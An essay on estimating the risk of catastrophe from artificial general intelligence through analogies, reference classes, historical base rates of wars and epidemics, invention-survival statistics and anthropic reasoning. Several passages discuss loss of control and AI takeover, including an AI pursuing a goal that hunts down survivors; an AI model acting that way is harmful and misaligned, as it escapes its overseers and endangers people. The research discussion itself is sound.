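# Estimating catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence without a precedent: what historical analogies and general processes can show

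## What counts as evidence for a catastrophe that has not happened

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Writers usually call AI far above the human level superhuman AGI or superintelligence. Many AI researchers, including some at the companies trying to build AGI, think it could cause a disaster worse than any war, while others think the danger is remote. AI systems have caused some serious incidents but no catastrophe, so anyone estimating the risk has to reason from other things, such as past wars and plagues, earlier inventions, what humans did to other animals, the nuclear arms race, and the record of ordinary software.

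A catastrophe here means an event above a stated threshold of harm. Two common thresholds are the death of 1% and of 10% of humanity, today roughly 80 million and 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, so the term also covers outcomes in which everybody survives. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. This is one way an existential catastrophe could happen, though a small, local loss of control might kill no one.

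### Why the threshold and the period come first

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used historical statistics that might bear on superhuman AGI to make starting estimates. His estimates of the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4% depending on how he combined them. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Either set could be reported as "the risk from AI", although the second measures how much AGI would control rather than the probability of disaster, and some of that control might be harmless or welcome. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the two ranges.

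The period an estimate covers matters as much. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 1% over ten years and about 4.9% over fifty, and it approaches certainty over a long enough future. Freitas-Groff therefore kept separate estimates for ten years, fifty years and the whole life of a single event, because some risks recur every year and others come from a one-time event, such as an invention.

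Risk estimates also depend on which disasters they count and what they assume. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6%, and through any AGI-related cause at about 12%. Both figures assume that somebody develops AGI by 2070. A reader who thinks that only 50% likely should halve the 12% to get 6%. This 6% covers all AGI-related causes and accounts for the chance that AGI isn't developed by 2070, while the first covers only loss of control and assumes that it is.

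### Similar cases and the details of this one

Three kinds of reasoning use the past to draw conclusions about AGI. The first is analogy, which means inferring that two things share a further feature because they share others. The second uses a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency, the base rate, can serve as a first estimate. Forecasters call this estimate a prior, the probability they hold before looking at evidence specific to the case. The third uses a general process, a recurring pattern with a known mechanism, such as the spread of a new technology or an arms race, which may govern the new case too. This kind of reasoning depends on whether the same causes are at work, so it hardly matters how closely AGI resembles, say, a missile.

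Psychologists draw a related distinction between forecasting from the record of similar cases (the outside view) and forecasting from the details of the case at hand (the inside view). In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed overoptimistic forecasts on the inside view, in which people anchor predictions on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past.

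Daniel Kahneman recalls in McKinsey Quarterly that, while writing a textbook with a team, he asked each member to note privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers, including the one from the team's curriculum expert, clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how other such teams had fared. *The outside view* reproduces the expert's reply that about 40% never finished and the rest took seven to ten years. The expert also rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

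The outside view did well there because the other teams had attempted the same task and the expert remembered the failures along with the successes. There is no comparable record for AGI, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* denies that extinction from AI has any good reference class. We can always take the inside view, but the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt warns in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* that most stories about the future are too specific to be probable, and that they follow short causal chains while real events have many causes. This is a good reason to distrust any one detailed story of an AI takeover, but a weaker reason to think the total risk is small, since many improbable stories can add up to a sizeable probability.

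People now use "outside view" to mean many different things. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the meanings he had heard. They included comparing with a reference class, extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and feeling that AI doom sounds too much like science fiction. One well-known model of when AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He had the impression that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought this was harmful because the research favouring the outside view concerns reference classes, and people claim its authority for hunches. He asked everyone to stop using "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead. Some readers who liked the essay kept using the terms. One later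 reviewer thought they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking at mechanisms, provided nobody takes "outside" to mean "backed by science".

Kokotajlo also accepted a correction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that much so-called reference-class forecasting is only analogy, because a proper reference class needs a larger sample of more closely similar cases. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that the reasoning is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. This standard is hard to meet for AGI. For example, a mammoth and a giant ground sloth, two large animals that met human hunters, resemble each other far more than either resembles a civilisation facing a machine it built.

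Opponents can also keep proposing rival reference classes indefinitely, which critics call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff does not find this objection very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

### How an analogy works

Most historical cases that people apply to AGI are analogies by Yudkowsky's rule, so it helps to know what makes an analogy good. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard account in 1966. She sorted the features of the two things being compared into a positive analogy of features known to be shared, a negative analogy of features known to differ, and a neutral analogy of features not yet known to hold in the second case (Bartha 2015, *Analogy in the natural sciences*). Her simplest example is whether there might be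 humans on the Moon. The right-hand column below sorts a common AI analogy in the same way.

| | From the Earth to the Moon | From humans among animals to AGI among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be shared | Both are spheres | The newcomer is better at intellectual work |
| Known to differ | The Moon has no atmosphere | People build and train AI; no animal designed humans |
| Not yet known | Does the Moon have humans? | Does the less capable party lose control of its future? |

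Hesse set three conditions for an argument from analogy. The two things must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the known differences between the two must not include any essential feature of the first. The Moon inference fails the last condition because humans need air and the Moon has none.

Counting similarities is no substitute for this, because a closer match can make an inference weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but ancient Mars was more likely to have life because cold works against it. The encyclopedia also finds Hesse's conditions somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin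 relied on twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity when he predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, and he knew of no cause that connected those properties. Which features count as essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for valid inferences by analogy.

Bartha proposes testing an analogy by first stating what connected the known features to the outcome in the original case, then asking whether anything known about the new case breaks that connection. The right-hand column of the table gives an example. If humans came to dominate other animals through ability alone, it matters little that people build AI. If it also mattered that the animals had no say in what humans wanted, then the fact that people build AI is a critical difference, and the argument depends on how well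 developers can shape an AI system's aims. The analogy cannot settle that question, but it shows what the disagreement is about.

### What a past case can supply

Historical cases are most useful when they can supply a frequency, the share of attempts that ended in disaster. This requires a list of cases compiled without regard to their outcomes, and the cases must be similar enough to AGI that it could belong on the list.

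A list of cases with no disasters can still put an upper bound on the disaster rate. If the rate were 3%, 100 cases would include at least one disaster about 95% of the time, so 100 cases without one make any higher rate hard to believe. By the same standard, five cases without a disaster rule out only rates above about 45%. The bound is weaker still for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a case in which it happened.

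Some cases supply a mechanism by which harm comes about. In an arms race, for example, each side may cut corners on safety for fear that the other will get there first. This doesn't give a percentage risk for AI, but we can check whether AI developers have rivals, whether coming first brings a large prize, and whether safety work slows them down. If the mechanism turns out to be absent, the case becomes much weaker evidence.

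Some cases prove only that a thing is possible, and one example is enough for that. *Analogy bank for AI safety* presents an imagined argument with an optimist who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. Cigarettes are a counterexample, but they leave open whether AI would also do more harm than good.

Philosophers similarly distinguish two senses of "plausible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible hypothesis in the first sense has some degree of probability, while one in the second sense has merely passed a first screening and deserves investigation. Many analogies in science aim only at the second sense, and translating between the two is difficult. Showing that an AI takeover deserves study does not by itself give a reason to estimate its probability at 10% rather than 0.1%.

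### The quarrel over AI analogies

Commentators disagree about whether analogies belong in the debate at all. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) collected ten from well-known commentators, including comparisons of AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. He complains that listeners mistake these analogies for arguments and come away believing that the speaker has a credible model of how AI will behave. He also thinks people choose them for effect. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when young but can maul its keeper once grown. Barnett asked why the comparison should not be to a golden retriever instead. He grants that the chimpanzee analogy shows that misalignment, in which an AI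 system has aims its makers did not intend, is logically possible, but denies that it shows misalignment is likely.

Critics answered that a comparison can be judged only by the conclusion someone draws from it. Future AI will resemble aliens, domestic animals and today's chatbots in some ways and differ from them in others. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings even though fields are not made of string. On this view, an analogy is sound when it makes one specific point and the two things are alike on that point. Other critics questioned Barnett's alternative, which is to make detailed arguments about AI itself. They objected that AGI does not exist yet, and that his own expectation that AI will develop within human society under close inspection extrapolates from present systems. One of them added that present systems may be the more dangerous comparison, because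 it seems so apt that people forget to doubt it.

Much of this disagreement disappears once each side says what it wants the analogy to show. Both accept the chimpanzee as proof that a well-behaved young animal can become dangerous, but neither can use it to estimate how often that happens. Barnett advises anyone who wants a base rate to look for all the relevant examples, including those that weaken the analogy, and this advice is hard to fault. For animals raised by people, those examples include retrievers, which usually stay gentle as adults.

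Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), catalogues 55 metaphors, sorted by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) or its side effects (a pollutant). The choice of metaphor can sway opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read of it as a "virus", although a majority in both groups favoured such policies. He suggests asking of any AI metaphor which others could have been used instead and which features it hides. The comparison with electricity, for example, leaves out that AI agents can take actions nobody specifically asked for.

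## Wars, famines and epidemics: how often large catastrophes have occurred

The most direct substitute for a record of AI catastrophes is a record of other catastrophes. Jacob Steinhardt compiled one for *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* (2023) by merging Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He divided each death toll by the world population at the start of the event. He left out technological disasters, because their tolls were much smaller, and genocides, because war death tolls often already include them.

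Steinhardt's list has 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He narrowed it to events that killed at least 1% in under a decade. Seventeen qualify, the earliest being Qin's wars of unification in China in the third century BC. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same essay, lists all seventeen. World War II killed 3.1% of humanity, the flu of 1918–20 killed 2.2%, and the cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico in the 1540s killed 1.7%. The other eight since 1500 (six famines, a smallpox epidemic in Mexico and World War I) each killed between 1.1% and 1.4%.

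### From 1% of humanity to 10%

Steinhardt found that among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to severity, a pattern called Zipf's law. Events that kill at least 10% of humanity should therefore be about a tenth as common as those that kill at least 1%. The rate for the 1% threshold is 0.02 a year, so the rate for 10% is about 0.002 a year, or once in five centuries. The chance of at least one such event in 25 years is then 1 − 0.998^25, or about 5%.

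Only two events on the list exceeded 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%), and nothing since 1500 has come near that level. The 0.2% a year therefore comes from the curve rather than from counting events. Counting two events over the roughly 2,250 years that the list spans would give a little under 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 25 years. The five centuries without such an event are consistent with the higher figure, because at 0.2% a year a gap that long has about a one in three chance of happening.

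The slope of the curve is less certain than its starting point. If frequency halved each time severity doubled, five or six of the 11 events since 1500 should have killed at least 2%, but only two did. The slope therefore depends heavily on the two plagues. An inverse-square rule, under which frequency falls to a quarter each time severity doubles, fits the 11 events better and would cut the 25-year chance to about 0.5%.

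Larger datasets, by contrast, suggest that the largest events are more common than Steinhardt's rule implies. An exponent α describes the slope, with the rate of events at least as large as x falling as 1/x^α. Steinhardt's rule has an exponent of 1, and a smaller exponent makes the largest events more common. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found an exponent of about 0.63 for 565 conflicts since AD 1. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) implies 0.54 to 0.64 for three databases of wars and conflicts. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted 0.34 to the larger epidemics in a list of 72. The table applies these exponents to Steinhardt's rate of 2% a year for events that kill at least 1%.

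| Exponent | Where it comes from | How much rarer events become when severity rises tenfold | Chance of a 10% event in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A closer match to the 11 events since 1500 | 100 times | 0.5% |
| 1 | Steinhardt, all events above 1% | 10 times | 5% |
| 0.63 | Cirillo and Taleb, wars | 4.3 times | 11% |
| 0.34 | Corral, epidemics | 2.2 times | 20% |

The two lowest exponents may not apply here, because most of the events used to estimate them killed far less than 1% of humanity. Steinhardt's curve is also flatter in that range. Events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity occur about 0.08 times a year, while Zipf's law predicts 0.2. Events that kill at least 1% occur about 0.02 times a year, so the exponent between the two thresholds is about 0.6, close to the one for wars. Steinhardt suggests that smaller events may be missing from the records, or that the true curve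 may be log-normal, which gets steeper as severity rises. Five percent is a reasonable middle figure, but 1% or 10% would also fit the data.

### Heavy tails and the step to extinction

Catastrophes have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law (a curve with a constant exponent, like those above) but kept their real average of 1.7 metres. Some 180 million people would stand 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would match the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. If we measured people one by one, most would be tiny, and the running average would jump when we reached a giant. When we add up the shares of humanity killed by each event on Steinhardt's list, the two plagues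 account for more than three-fifths of the total.

A catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population is still within the range of recorded events, since the Black Death killed more than twice that share. Extinction is far outside that range. Extrapolating the curve that far using Zipf's law gives a 0.02% annual chance of an event that kills everyone, or one every 5,000 years, yet humans have existed for about 300,000 years.

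No war or disease can kill more people than are alive, so the distribution of deaths must have an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb built this limit into their model of war deaths. But no war in their data killed more than 19% of humanity, their figure for China's Three Kingdoms period, so the data can't show what happens near the limit. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), they made the same point about pandemics, that the observed events alone can't distinguish a tail with a distant upper limit from one with no limit.

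Corral reanalysed the epidemics from that study and found that even the type of curve is uncertain. A log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted all 72 epidemics, while a power law fitted only the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people. He also applied Cirillo and Taleb's tests to simulated log-normal data, and the results looked just like those for the real epidemics. The two curves nearly coincide over most of the recorded range, but beyond it the log-normal implies that the largest epidemics are rarer.

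The causes may also change as disasters get larger. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs short of new ones. A disaster can kill a tenth of humanity without reaching any remote islands, but extinction would require killing the people there too. So the fit is some help in estimating the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, but almost none in estimating the chance of extinction.

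### Missing records and the calm since 1950

In Steinhardt's data, the rate of every kind of event jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Famines should have become less common as technology improved, so he suspects that the later records are more complete. The epidemic list has the same problem. Corral points out that it contains only the Black Death between a Japanese smallpox outbreak in 735 and the next entry in 1485, but about one epidemic every two years after 2000. Starting the count in 1500 leaves out the least complete records, and if any events are still missing, the true rate is above 2%.

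Old death tolls are also doubtful. Steinhardt's list includes the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, with 13 million dead, or 4.6% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the real toll could be a tenth of that, which would be too low for the list. Historians long relied on tax censuses, and the apparent fall in population may partly reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors after the rebellion. Cirillo and Taleb found that their exponent barely changed when they varied the death tolls or dropped events at random. Corral objects to their use of a similar check on the epidemic data, because resampling a biased record doesn't remove the bias.

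The ten-year limit excludes the Mongol conquests and the Three Kingdoms wars, which went on for generations. Cirillo and Taleb regard any such cut-off as arbitrary. The class would also exclude an AI catastrophe that unfolded over twenty years, or one in which people permanently lost control of their future but stayed alive.

No event on the stricter list, which has a threshold of 1%, began after 1939. At the lower threshold of 0.1%, Steinhardt counts nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. Major wars fell from five to one over the same period, and epidemics from two to one, though COVID-19 has occurred since. The absence of 1% events since 1939 is only weak evidence that the danger has fallen. If the chance of such an event were 2% a year, eighty years would pass without one about one time in five.

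Clauset tested whether chance could explain the relative calm between states from 1940 to 2003, when only five wars reached the top quarter by battle deaths. He kept the starting years of the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, gave each war a random death toll from the record, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The calm would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance. Clauset concedes that, with only 95 wars, the test could miss a modest change in the underlying risk.

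The number of conflicts has meanwhile risen. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths. Those deaths amount to about 0.003% of humanity, or roughly 1/300 of the 1% threshold.

Famine is different because better production and storage of food plausibly explain its decline. Six of the 11 events since 1500 were famines. If famines on that scale are over, the rate of 1% events falls to about 1% a year. The chance of a 10% event would probably fall by less, since both events of that size were epidemics.

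### What AI has in common with past causes

None of these events involved AI, so the count gives only a background rate. To connect it to AI, Steinhardt asked what had caused the worst events, drawing also on the extinctions of other species. He found three main groups of causes:

- natural events on a regional or global scale, including changes in climate and famines
- new, well-adapted organisms that copy themselves, such as pathogens
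- coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power

His explanation is that a global disaster must either start large or have some way to grow, and that copying and coordination are both ways to grow.

AI has some of these properties. Software can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and humans have had no chance to adapt to it. Humans evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150, while developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in much larger ones. AI could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. However, no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe at the 1% threshold, and AI might help prevent famines or calm politics by making people richer. Steinhardt gives these counterarguments less weight because they apply to many technologies, while almost no other technology can copy itself, adapt and coordinate.

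This is a good reason to treat AI as more dangerous than, say, the railway, but we can't estimate a frequency from it, because Steinhardt started from the disasters rather than from a full list of self-replicators and organised groups. Most pathogens cause no pandemic, and most governments never start a world war. The link between copying and killing is also weaker for AI. A virus harms its host by multiplying inside it, but copying a program doesn't in itself harm anyone, so the danger depends largely on what the AI systems aim at and what they control.

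Many of the worst events had several causes. In the prevailing account of the Black Death, a changing climate drove rodents into populated parts of Asia, and famine had weakened Europeans before the disease arrived. AI might likewise contribute to a war or an epidemic, and historians would later classify the deaths as due to war or disease.

Steinhardt starts from a 5% chance, based on the historical record, that some event kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he personally expects AI to add another 10%. AI alone would then be about twice as likely to kill that many people as all the historical causes together. That may be right, but the 10% is his own judgement, which he left to justify in a later essay, and it can't be derived from past wars, famines and epidemics.

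### Threats that researchers have measured

Another reference class is threats to humanity's existence. Freitas-Groff collected proposed causes of human extinction that had estimates with some empirical basis, including asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war and biological attacks. On average, such a threat has about a 0.005% chance, or 1 in 20,000, of ending humanity in fifty years. Extending Zipf's law to 100% deaths would give about a 1% chance over the same period for all causes combined.

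These estimates vary a lot in quality. The highest, 0.056% for bioterrorism, comes from assuming that a power law holds up to eight billion deaths, the same step that the epidemic data can't support. Several of the others count a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

Freitas-Groff argues for comparing AI with other things that people have said could end humanity, because the fear of extinction from AI rests mostly on argument. Extinction is also hard to cause by any means, since almost everyone would have to die at around the same time, and the other threats give some idea of how hard it is.

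The main objection is that an AI system pursuing a goal might look for survivors, which an asteroid doesn't do. Freitas-Groff therefore thinks the class average is probably too low for AGI. The record of low natural risk may also be a poor guide to recent man-made dangers, since nobody survives an extinction to record it. He also considers whether the average could be too high, because researchers have studied the threats in the class closely and the danger from AGI is more speculative.

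The average is hard to apply to AGI because the class includes only threats that somebody can estimate from data, which nobody can yet do for AGI. The average may still be a fair starting point for an AI disaster that spreads without intent, such as a failure of systems that people depend on. It is a poor starting point for AI that works against people, because most of the measured threats involve no adversary. Nuclear war and biological attack do, but neither has ever come close to killing everyone, so their figures are also extrapolations.

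## Earlier dangerous inventions that did not end humanity

Most of the measured threats are natural, while AGI would be an invention. People have invented many things that a worried observer could have expected to end humanity, and none has. If AGI belongs to this class, the record of the other inventions is evidence about its risk. That record contains no extinctions, but zero is a poor estimate of the risk from the next invention, because a possible outcome may simply not have happened yet.

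### Estimating a rate from zero failures

Suppose every threatening invention has the same chance p of ending humanity. The chance that humanity survives n of them is (1 − p)^n. If we reject any p that makes this chance less than a, the upper bound on p is 1 − a^(1/n). For a = 5%, this is roughly 3/n when n is large, so 100 cases without a disaster make any rate above 3% hard to believe. Engineers use the same arithmetic when they test software for rare failures.

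The true rate could lie anywhere below the bound, so a best guess requires a prior for p. The usual priors act like a few imaginary cases added to the record. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice for people who know little about the rate, adds half an extinction and half an escape. After n real escapes, it gives an estimated chance of 1/(2n + 2) that the next invention ends humanity. Laplace's uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, adds one of each and gives 1/(n + 2).

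Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys prior to a Wikipedia timeline of inventions. He selected the inventions for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction and sorted them into ten fairly distinct categories. With no extinction in ten categories, the estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5%, with an upper bound of 37% at a = 1%. When he instead counted the roughly 91 individual inventions, the estimate fell to about 0.5% and the bound to about 5%. His figures are in the top and bottom rows of the table, and the other rows show the results of other choices.

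| | 10 categories | 91 single inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Laplace's uniform prior | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Even odds that no invention can end humanity, otherwise uniform | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Upper bound, a = 5% | 26% | 3.2% |
| Upper bound, a = 1% | 37% | 4.9% |

Laplace's prior nearly doubles the estimate for ten categories, from 1/22 to 1/12. The row below it is for someone who starts with a 50% credence that no invention can end humanity and otherwise has no idea of the rate. After ten categories that did not end humanity, that credence rises to 11/12, and the estimate for the next invention is 1/12 × 1/12, or 0.7%. People who agree about all ten categories can therefore differ by a factor of twelve because they started with different priors.

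The Jeffreys prior starts from an average risk of 50%, and observing ten dangerous inventions that did not cause extinction divides that by eleven, to about 4.5%. Starting from 1%, with equally little weight on that initial estimate, would give 0.09%. Freitas-Groff expects his extinction figures to be too high because they start from 50% and leave out everything else we know, such as how long humans have survived. He suggests treating even the 4.5% as something like an upper limit.

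It is as unclear how to count past inventions as it is which prior to use. Counting each invention as a separate test can overcount. If the list included twenty kinds of gun, people who had survived the first few would have learned little from surviving the rest. Using broad categories can undercount, since the hydrogen bomb raised questions that the first atomic bombs had not settled. Choosing what to include also relies on hindsight, because we know that these inventions did not end humanity and may have forgotten how they looked at the time. Freitas-Groff tried to get around this by taking the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction, and assuming that a similar share of past ones would have seemed as threatening. This implies only seven or eight past cases and gives an estimate of 5.9%.

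He also asked how often an invention transforms the world, as writing did. Because this has happened before, the prior matters less, but the way of counting matters just as much. The estimated chance within ten years is about 20% when counting by category of potentially transformative invention, and 1.4% when counting by historic invention.

### Bostrom's urn

These formulas assume that inventions are alike enough for the safety of one to be evidence about the next. One way to examine that assumption is with a metaphor from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A ball can't be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the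 civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states become far better at stopping dangerous individuals and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade, so a black ball need not cause extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks the evidence does not justify confidence that it is false.

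Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which an atomic bomb needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Any science student could then have destroyed a city, and among millions of people some would have wanted to. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know how hard a bomb would be to make. The example shows that the safety of an invention can depend on facts of nature its inventors have yet to discover, but it does not show how often such facts make an invention dangerous.

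The metaphor also shows how a low risk per invention may add up to a high total risk if people keep inventing. Under Laplace's prior, after 91 draws without a black ball, the chance that the next draw is black is only about 1%, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 92 draws is 50%.

Bostrom admits that an urn of identical-feeling balls is too simple a model. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, in which case we should give more weight to what is known about AGI in particular and less to the average invention. Elastic bands might also join some balls, so that drawing one pulls out others, and 91 inventions would then amount to fewer than 91 independent tests. He also pictures the urn as a long tube, because some technologies have to come before others, so the balls already drawn are not a random sample of the whole urn.

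Ćirković objects more strongly in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He regards the urn as a very crude model of real technology, and notes that luck is hard to prove. Engineers develop technologies in steps that build on existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. He compares this to how a car mechanic can know which parts tend to fail without knowing every part in detail. The map does not exist yet, and he accepts that critics may think the task too complex.

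Nuclear scientists did check for one catastrophic risk before the first nuclear test. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But American scientists underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a new hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. They predicted between 4 and 8 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom calls it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. Scientists can therefore foresee some of the dangers of a new invention, but it is hard to measure how reliably.

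Physicists had better evidence about particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth, because natural particles had been striking the Moon at high energies for 4.5 billion years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports that one group used the Moon's survival to bound the risk of disaster over the ten-year life of a collider in New York State. The bounds ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. There is no comparable natural record for AGI.

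### If inventions grow more powerful

The 26% bound for ten categories assumes that each carried the same risk. If the risk instead rose by a tenth from each category to the next, the bound for the eleventh would be 39%. If it doubled each time, the eleventh would carry about as much risk as the previous ten together. The bound would then be 95%, so surviving the first ten would provide almost no information about the risk from the next invention.

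Inventions have probably become more dangerous in one respect, because older weapons such as the crossbow could not have killed everyone. Suppose we count only inventions that could plausibly have killed a tenth of humanity on their own, and that only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens qualify. The Jeffreys estimate for the next such invention is then 1/6, or 17%, and the upper bound at a = 1% is 90%. Two cases are too few to support a more precise estimate, and the 17% comes mostly from the prior.

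Protection may also have improved. People now have vaccines, larger food stores and more scientists who look for hazards in advance, and Bostrom allows that civilisation may be getting better at handling black balls. If the risk had halved with each category, the 26% bound would fall to about 0.15%. A record with no failures can't show whether the risk has risen or fallen, so evidence of a trend has to come from knowledge of the technologies themselves. For AGI, the argument for a rising risk is that earlier inventions did nothing without a person to use them, whereas AI agents can already carry out long tasks by themselves. This is a reason to expect AGI to differ from most of the inventions on the list, and so to rely less on the 0.5% that comes from counting them all equally.

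### The bound from humanity's long survival

Humans have a much longer record of surviving natural dangers than of surviving dangerous inventions. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to limit how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could plausibly be. It takes 200,000 years as a cautious figure for the age of our species. If the risk were above 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. If it were above 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century, the chance would be less than one in ten. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

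Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The highest cited estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but humans survived the most severe one of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

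None of this puts an upper bound on the risk from AGI. The method requires that the yearly risk has stayed constant or fallen, but humans faced neither nuclear weapons nor AI in their first 199,900 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious bound. They say humanity's survival so far is no reason to dismiss the risks of future technologies, including AGI.

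A simpler formula shows how much the length of the record matters. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, estimates the annual risk as 1/(3n) after n years without a failure. For 200,000 years of human history, this gives about 2 in a million a year. For the 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and his article, it gives about 0.4% a year, more than two thousand times as much. Much of that gap reflects the shorter record. The same formula would give any technology that had existed for one year, however harmless, a 33% chance of ending humanity in the next.

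Baum argues that the long record is of limited use even for natural hazards. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and today's global economy is far younger. A solar storm that would have done little to hunter-gatherers could disable power grids on which billions of people depend. He therefore thinks natural events may pose a larger threat to civilisation than the bound suggests. His objection is stronger for the collapse of civilisation than for extinction, since modern humans are also more numerous and live in more places than their ancestors did.

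### Whether survival biases the record

Anyone who counts past disasters will find that humanity survived them, whether the danger was small or large, because an extinction leaves nobody to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that ignoring this leads people to systematically underestimate the risk of events that could wipe out observers.

*Anthropic Shadow* gives a formula that shows how survivors can underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurred in some past period, and Q the chance that humans would survive it. Among the possible histories that still contain humans, the share with a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who used this share as their estimate of P would put it at 9% instead of 50%. If nobody could survive the catastrophe,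 survivors in other histories would find no past examples of it.

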